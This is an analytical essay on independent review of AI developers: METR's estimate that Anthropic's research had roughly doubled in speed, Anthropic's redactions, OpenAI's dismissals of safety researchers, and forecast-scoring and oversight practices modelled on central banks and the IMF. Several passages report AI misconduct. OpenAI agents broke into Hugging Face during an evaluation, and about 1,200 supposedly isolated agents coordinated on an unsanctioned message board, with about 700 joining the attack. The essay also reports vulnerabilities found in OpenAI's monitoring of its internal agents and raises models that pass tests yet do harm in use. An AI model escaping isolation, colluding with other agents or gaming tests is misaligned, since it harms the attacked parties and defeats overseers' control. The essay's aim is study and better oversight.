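| dprkay's fit, with a one-off jump and then a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

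A rough calculation from the 95% interval gives about a 40% chance that the index had been rising more than twice as fast. But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR found that most of its alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. The index alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold set at exactly 2.

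The unreleased models helped to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. The newer internal models continued the steeper trend, which counts against the view that Anthropic made one large advance with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges that someone could argue for that view from the public models alone. dprkay's fit still allows for a jump, but it also requires a faster trend afterwards.

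All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that can be graded. A model that improves on these tasks may not improve as much at choosing which experiment to run next, and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to such work.

### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It estimated that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. The team was not unanimous about the overall estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

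Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. The threshold, however, depends on a comparison with the past. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. On these figures, that factor would have been below 2 even in October, so Anthropic's statement could have been correct while progress was twice its old rate. This is one more reason why the August wording gave readers too little information.

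The most interesting rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have made the same technical advance as OpenAI, a year later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation. METR thinks AI had since become the main cause, but its reasons are largely redacted, so readers cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's argument.

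The public evidence from inside Anthropic is weak. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff who voted with emoji in informal polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight.

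Twelvefold faster work and twofold faster progress are easier to reconcile than they seem. Cotra treats progress as the sum of two growth rates, one for computing power and one for the efficiency of the software. If each used to contribute one unit a year and computing power still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires software to improve three times as fast. Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If output depends equally on the two, so that

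output = √(labour × experiments)

then tripling output with the same number of experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, and she raises it to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. But this calculation assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, so it cannot be used to show that it did. The match with an emoji poll is also thin support for a model whose answer changes so much with its assumptions. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had used similar reasoning in July to infer from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic produced that its researchers had become more than twice as productive. He noted that some colleagues disagreed.

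### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to say when Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the software was improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have led to a clear conclusion.

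Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and also called the details commercially sensitive. The safety reason is serious, because a report that helped competitors speed up would add to the danger it was meant to assess. But the commercial reason applies to exactly the same information, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

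Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Unlike with a redaction, nobody outside the company has seen the answer.

The terms of these reviews have varied. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished tests and surveys for its February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR saw some of these but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic,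 Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and that METR may publish its conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The November assessment shows how much such redactions can remove.

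### From "not yet" to "met"

In early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

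Anthropic changed its position in three months without accepting that its existing models had met the threshold. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and thought the measured acceleration was already enough. Under the policy, either an observation or an expectation can trigger the threshold, so Anthropic and Cotra could disagree about the present and still reach the same result. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR influenced the change. When Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold, METR had not yet published its report, but METR's staff had already spent eleven weeks at the company.

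The measurement and the forecast need different kinds of review. Other researchers can recalculate the acceleration as new models appear, and they can dispute the choice of tests and dates. To calculate the error in Anthropic's forecast, they would need to know what it predicted and when. METR saw the forecasts for a future model, but the public did not. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic can reply that its expectation was reasonable in November 2026, and outsiders will have no figure to compare with the result.

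Mowshowitz notes that before METR arrived at 1.9, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7, in documents published with two new models in the autumn. A central bank whose estimates kept moving in the same direction would suspect that it was adjusting them to news too slowly. Three estimates are too few to show that here, especially since the first was only a lower bound and the later ones included newer models.

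Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is a forecast too, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind it. Cotra extrapolates further, saying that a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The measured factor of 2 does not establish this, because research may have used up the easier improvements during the year it describes.

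### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. A recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

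In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

These statements can both be true, because the October report was about the rate of progress and Kavukcuoglu was talking about its cause. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But both come from the company, and an outsider would need data like those METR saw at Anthropic to choose between them.

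### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees feel free to say. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

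The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

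The public record does not show what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell from it who is right. A company can have good reason to restrict sensitive information even when it invites evaluators. But if employees do not know what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say less, regardless of what OpenAI intended.

### What the IMF's evaluators have and METR lacks

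Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

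The comparison with the IMF's evaluation office is closer than the one with bank supervisors, since neither METR nor the office can order changes.

| | IMF's evaluation office | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its mandate | Terms of reference and a Board that represents member governments | An agreement with the company |
| Choice of subject | The office's director decides | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic dropped one planned check |
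| Access to information | Anything internal, with very limited exceptions | Anthropic could refuse individual requests |
| Jobs with the institution | The director may not join its staff afterwards | One team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it |
| Response to findings | Written reply, Board discussion and a plan for carrying out what the Board endorses | No fixed procedure |

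METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It disclosed the job offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. These precautions were sensible, but METR chose them itself. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could make it lose access to companies in future. An evaluator in that position can have reason to hold back some criticism even if every report it writes is honest.

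Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has shown more independence than the essay suggested. It published its disagreement with the August report and told readers how much evidence was missing. It also published quickly, a week after its work at Anthropic ended. An evaluation on the 18-month timetable proposed for the IMF's office would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to train the next AI model, because models change too quickly.

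Outside reviewers find it harder to check whether problems have been fixed when they lack a lasting mandate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. By contrast, when the IMF promises its Board that it will make a correction, a later monitoring report records whether it did so.

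## Which review practices could serve AI developers and regulators

When METR finished its work at Anthropic, there was no standing procedure for following up its findings, and the public had no dated forecast for judging the company's expectations. Central banks and the IMF have practices that address both gaps. AI developers have barely tried most of these practices, so the case for borrowing them is an inference from economics. AI also lacks some of the conditions that make them work in that field.

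### Dated forecasts and simple benchmarks

Before training a model, a developer's staff could write down what they expect it to be able to do, by what date and with what probability. An outside evaluator would later score the forecast against the outcome and check whether it was more accurate than a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend. Developers know things about their next model that outsiders don't, and this comparison would show whether that knowledge improves their forecasts. If it doesn't, a regulator has little reason to rely on a developer's forecast that a dangerous capability is two years away.

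METR's time horizons are a good public series to try this on. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to roughly one hour. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

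Extending the March 2025 trend by 20 months gives

forecast = 1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours

The outcome was 3.7 times as long. Since horizons grow by doubling, it is convenient to measure the error in doublings:

error = log₂(27 ÷ 7.2) ≈ 1.9

The table compares the trend with two other simple rules. The last rule uses a faster pace that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described as possible for 2024.

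| Rule | Forecast for November 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | +4.8 |
| Doubling every seven months | 7.2 hours | +1.9 |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours | −0.2 |

The March 2025 paper described the seven-month trend but made no forecast for November 2026. It forecast when AI could do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 hours, and gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. It added that this could happen by early 2027 if the pace of 2024–2025 continued. From 27 hours, even the old seven-month pace would reach 167 hours around mid-2028, so the interval will prove too late unless growth becomes slower than it was before 2025. Anyone who publishes two trends can later point to the one that fit better, so a forecast meant for scoring needs a single set of probabilities.

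Ajeya Cotra of METR made such a forecast in January 2026, putting the end-of-year horizon at 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess to over 100 hours. November's 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast. She may have overreacted to one result, or METR's new tasks may be harder than the ones she had in mind. Because she dated and published both forecasts, others can at least investigate which explanation is right.

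The main weakness of such forecasts is that a developer partly controls the outcome. It can train a model for the test, delay a release or interpret a vague goal generously. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but did not specify how often the system has to succeed. Setting a dated goal and reporting on it was better than doing neither, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be a stronger test if OpenAI agreed the pass mark with an outside party now.

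Publishing forecasts before a model's release can also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. A developer could instead give them to an outside evaluator or regulator, who would publish them after the release. The forecasts need an outside holder because a company that kept them itself could write several and later show only the most accurate one.

### Splitting up a miss

The Bank of England measured how much of its 2022 inflation error came from energy prices by rerunning its old forecast with the actual prices. A developer that uses a model to forecast could break down its errors in a similar way. In a hypothetical case, staff forecast a time horizon of 8 hours and the new system reaches 32, an error of two doublings.

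| Step | Time horizon | Part of the error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 8 hours | |
| Forecast before staff adjusted it | 10 hours | Judgment, 0.3 |
| Same, with the computing power actually used | 16 hours | Inputs, 0.7 |
| Outcome on the old tests | 20 hours | Model and surprises, 0.3 |
| Outcome on the new tests | 32 hours | Measurement, 0.7 |

Each part of the error calls for a different response. The company could stop adjusting forecasts downward, plan for more computing power, repair its model or, if only the tests changed, leave its methods alone. Without splitting the error, it might repair a model that caused little of it.

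METR's trend assumed nothing about computing power or staff, so this kind of review can examine only its measurement. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6, mostly because of the new tasks and chance. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which adds about one doubling over 20 months. Economic data are revised in much the same way. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

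Changes in measurement could therefore account for a good part of the 1.9 doublings, but probably not most of them. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since the start of 2024 was already 109 days, about half the seven-month figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. Horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all the tasks equally changes the one-hour starting point and the 27-hour outcome by the same factor, so it does not change the number of doublings.

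Errors that grow with task length would not cancel out, and long tasks are the hardest to time. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Another possible distortion seems to work the other way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so if this is right, growth should have slowed afterwards.

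The cleanest check would be to run the best model of March 2025 on the November 2026 tasks. If its horizon were 1.5 hours instead of one, the change of tasks would account for about 0.6 of the 1.9 doublings.

When AI does part of the research, it is harder to separate forecast errors caused by wrong inputs from those caused by the forecasting model. The Bank of England can treat the price of gas as coming from outside its model, but an AI developer can't treat the amount of research that way because its own AI affects it. Suppose a developer underestimates how much its AI will help to build its successors. If the developer reran the forecast with the amount of research actually done, it would attribute the miss to inputs, when the mistake was failing to foresee that AI would increase them.

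### No agreed target

Economists dispute the causes of inflation but mostly accept the published rate, and AI capability has no equivalent figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a general capability index, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

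Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. A forecast of 7 hours for November 2026 would have been too high by that figure, but it was far too low on METR's own tasks. Both results can be correct, because tasks with automatic scoring are tidier than real work. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

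In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as a temperature scale does. This is a serious objection to scoring forecasts of "capability", and to any rule triggered when progress doubles in speed. The objection matters less for forecasts of specific events, such as whether a model will break into a particular test network without help by June. A developer could forecast a dozen such events, choosing ones that would each change its precautions.

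### An evaluation office that reports to the board

A large developer could set up a permanent evaluation office modelled on the IMF's. The board would appoint the office's head for one fixed term, the head would choose what to examine, and staff would have to provide any document the office requested. The office would report to the board, preferably to its non-executive directors, and check a year later whether management had done what it promised. It could use material too sensitive to publish and follow up on problems after a visiting evaluator had left.

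The IMF's Executive Board represents governments, whose citizens suffer when the Fund misjudges a crisis. A company's board answers mainly to shareholders, who would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophic accident. A review office could therefore be independent of management and still report to people with a reason to accept that risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh other interests against profit, but the public does not elect them. Sending the office's reports to a regulator as well would reduce this problem and make it harder for directors to quietly drop a finding.

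Models change faster than the office can finish a full evaluation. It would do better to examine the company's regular practices, such as how staff choose tests or who can overrule a warning, and leave each new model to faster reviewers.

### Testing the rules against the opposite problem

The Fed wrote its 2020 framework for an economy with too little inflation and did not simulate what would happen if inflation surged. AI developers could make a similar mistake with their safety frameworks, the published rules that link a model's capabilities to the precautions it requires. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer that rewrote its rules after such an incident would naturally focus on agents that attack openly. Reviewers should also consider a model that passes every test and does harm only in ordinary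 use.

Rules about the speed of research need the same treatment. Suppose AI does nearly all of a company's research, but a shortage of computing power keeps progress at its old pace. A rule triggered only by acceleration would not take effect, although people might understand much less of what the company was building. Reviewers would find this gap by working through the scenario, without having to judge how likely it is.

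A five-year review cycle makes little sense for such rules. METR's latest estimate is that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow tenfold in one year and double almost 17 times in five. An earlier check can quickly prove useful. In August 2025, five months after METR published its estimate of a seven-month doubling time, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at that pace gives about 24 hours for November 2026.

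Frequent reviews are risky because a company can use them to relax a rule just as the rule begins to cost it money. Central banks keep a framework for years partly so that the public can rely on it. An AI developer could keep its goals and division of authority fixed for several years, but review its tests and thresholds with each major model and at least twice a year. Stricter rules would apply immediately, while looser ones would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that nobody could change the rules to let a finished model through.

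### Dissent and published replies

Members of the FOMC can vote against a decision and give their reasons, though none did in 2021. An AI developer could let any researcher file a dated objection to a risk judgment. The developer would send the objection unedited to the board and the outside evaluator, and forbid managers from penalising the researcher. It could also promise to respond publicly to outside findings within, say, 60 days, stating which it accepts, what it will change and by when. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would be useful on its own.

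The most likely objection from a company's own staff is that such a channel would fill with warnings. Each takes little effort to write, and after an accident at least one will look prophetic. The IMF's staff made a similar point about false alarms. Asking for a probability and a date with each warning would help, because evaluators could then score all the warnings, including those that came to nothing, along with the official forecasts. It would not help with the rarest dangers, because no one can score forecasts of them.

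A different risk with public replies is that lawyers may end up writing them, and a company can use secrecy as an excuse to leave out the important part. The IMF's experience suggests that a reply is much more useful if someone later checks whether its promises were kept.

### Secrecy, competition and irreversible harm

Central banks also keep information secret, but most of it becomes less sensitive with time. The FOMC releases full transcripts after about five years, when they can no longer move markets. A training method may help a competitor, or someone with bad intentions, for as long as it works, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. Delaying publication would partly solve this problem, since methods lose their value quickly when the field moves fast. A second evaluator with full access could also check the first one's reasoning without publishing anything.

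Competition is harder to deal with. The Fed does not lose business to other central banks if it admits a mistake or waits a month for better data, but a developer that delays a model may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety, because companies copy practices that attract good employees. That may work for practices recruits can see, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to work for an internal office that mainly reports unwelcome findings outsiders may not read. For such practices, a legal duty on all large developers seems necessary.

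The economists' methods also work only when an error is survivable. The Fed raised rates late and still brought inflation down, and the IMF could study the 2008 crisis afterwards. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a year and would prevent a loss of 10,000 units. It is worth having if the annual risk of that loss exceeds 0.01%. Even if the risk were ten times as high, there would be about a 90% chance of a century without an accident. Reviewers could not use a record of forecasts to distinguish these risks in time, so they would have to judge the reasoning, the safeguards and how bad the outcome would be if the optimists were wrong.

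Near misses can fill part of the gap, as March and his colleagues suggested for organisations with little experience of disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good one to study. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings are direct evidence that isolation failed and that agents can coordinate. Developers can test for both weaknesses again after trying to fix them.

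Near misses are much less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. With ten serious near misses a year, the annual risk is almost 10% if one in 100 such incidents ends in catastrophe, but 0.1% if one in 10,000 does. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, because estimating it requires cases that did end in catastrophe. The number of reported near misses is also misleading, because it rises when companies look harder and would soon fall if a regulator punished every report.

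### What the law already requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) each cover some of the five practices. The EU code, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

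| Practice | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | Estimate when a model will reach the next tier of risk, with reasons | None required |
| Splitting errors | None required | None required |
| Evaluation reporting to the board | Assign someone to assure the board, or another independent body, that risk management is adequate | Describe internal governance |
| Framework review | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework, for example after a near miss | At least once a year; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
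| Protected dissent | No retaliation against staff who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel, with regular reports to directors |

Under the Code, the yearly assessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the next 12 months and whether the company followed it. The EU's AI Office receives the framework unredacted, but the public may see only a summary. In California, a developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. A later reviewer could then check whether the redactions were justified.

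Neither set of rules requires a company to compare last year's expectations with what happened or to reply publicly to an outside evaluator. The comparison would be easy to add in Europe, where companies that sign the Code already have to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. The AI Office could ask them to report each year how accurate their previous estimate was.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Much still depends on how officials apply them, because a yearly review that only changes the date on a framework might satisfy the letter of the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect other states and countries.

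### What Amodei's proposals would add

In November 2026 Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause.

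The largest change from current rules is that an unfavourable review could stop something, whereas the IMF's evaluators and METR can only publish and persuade. Embedded evaluators would also no longer depend on a company's invitation, which would address part of Gyges's criticism of METR's position at Anthropic. But the outline would not by itself create a record of scored forecasts, and evaluators can be embedded in a company without having a right to a reply.

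Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). His objection has some merit, because a company's chief executive is proposing rules for his competitors, and large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Congress therefore has reason to examine who would bear the costs, but the objection does not show that the rules would fail. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

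Other critics of the industry want more government control. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law (ARI, 2026). Government standards would address a limit of all five review practices, which can show whether a company followed its own rules and learned from its errors, but not how much risk the public should accept.

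*The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a board to watch over the stability of AI worldwide and compared its role with that of the IMF and other financial institutions. The IMF's reluctance to criticise its most powerful members suggests that such a board would find it hardest to criticise the United States and China, the members it would depend on most.

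Amodei's waiting period would also limit the kind of review possible. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question about the company, which is most of a 90-day wait and longer than a 60-day one. Evaluators would need to be in place, with the developer's forecasts already on file, before the wait began.
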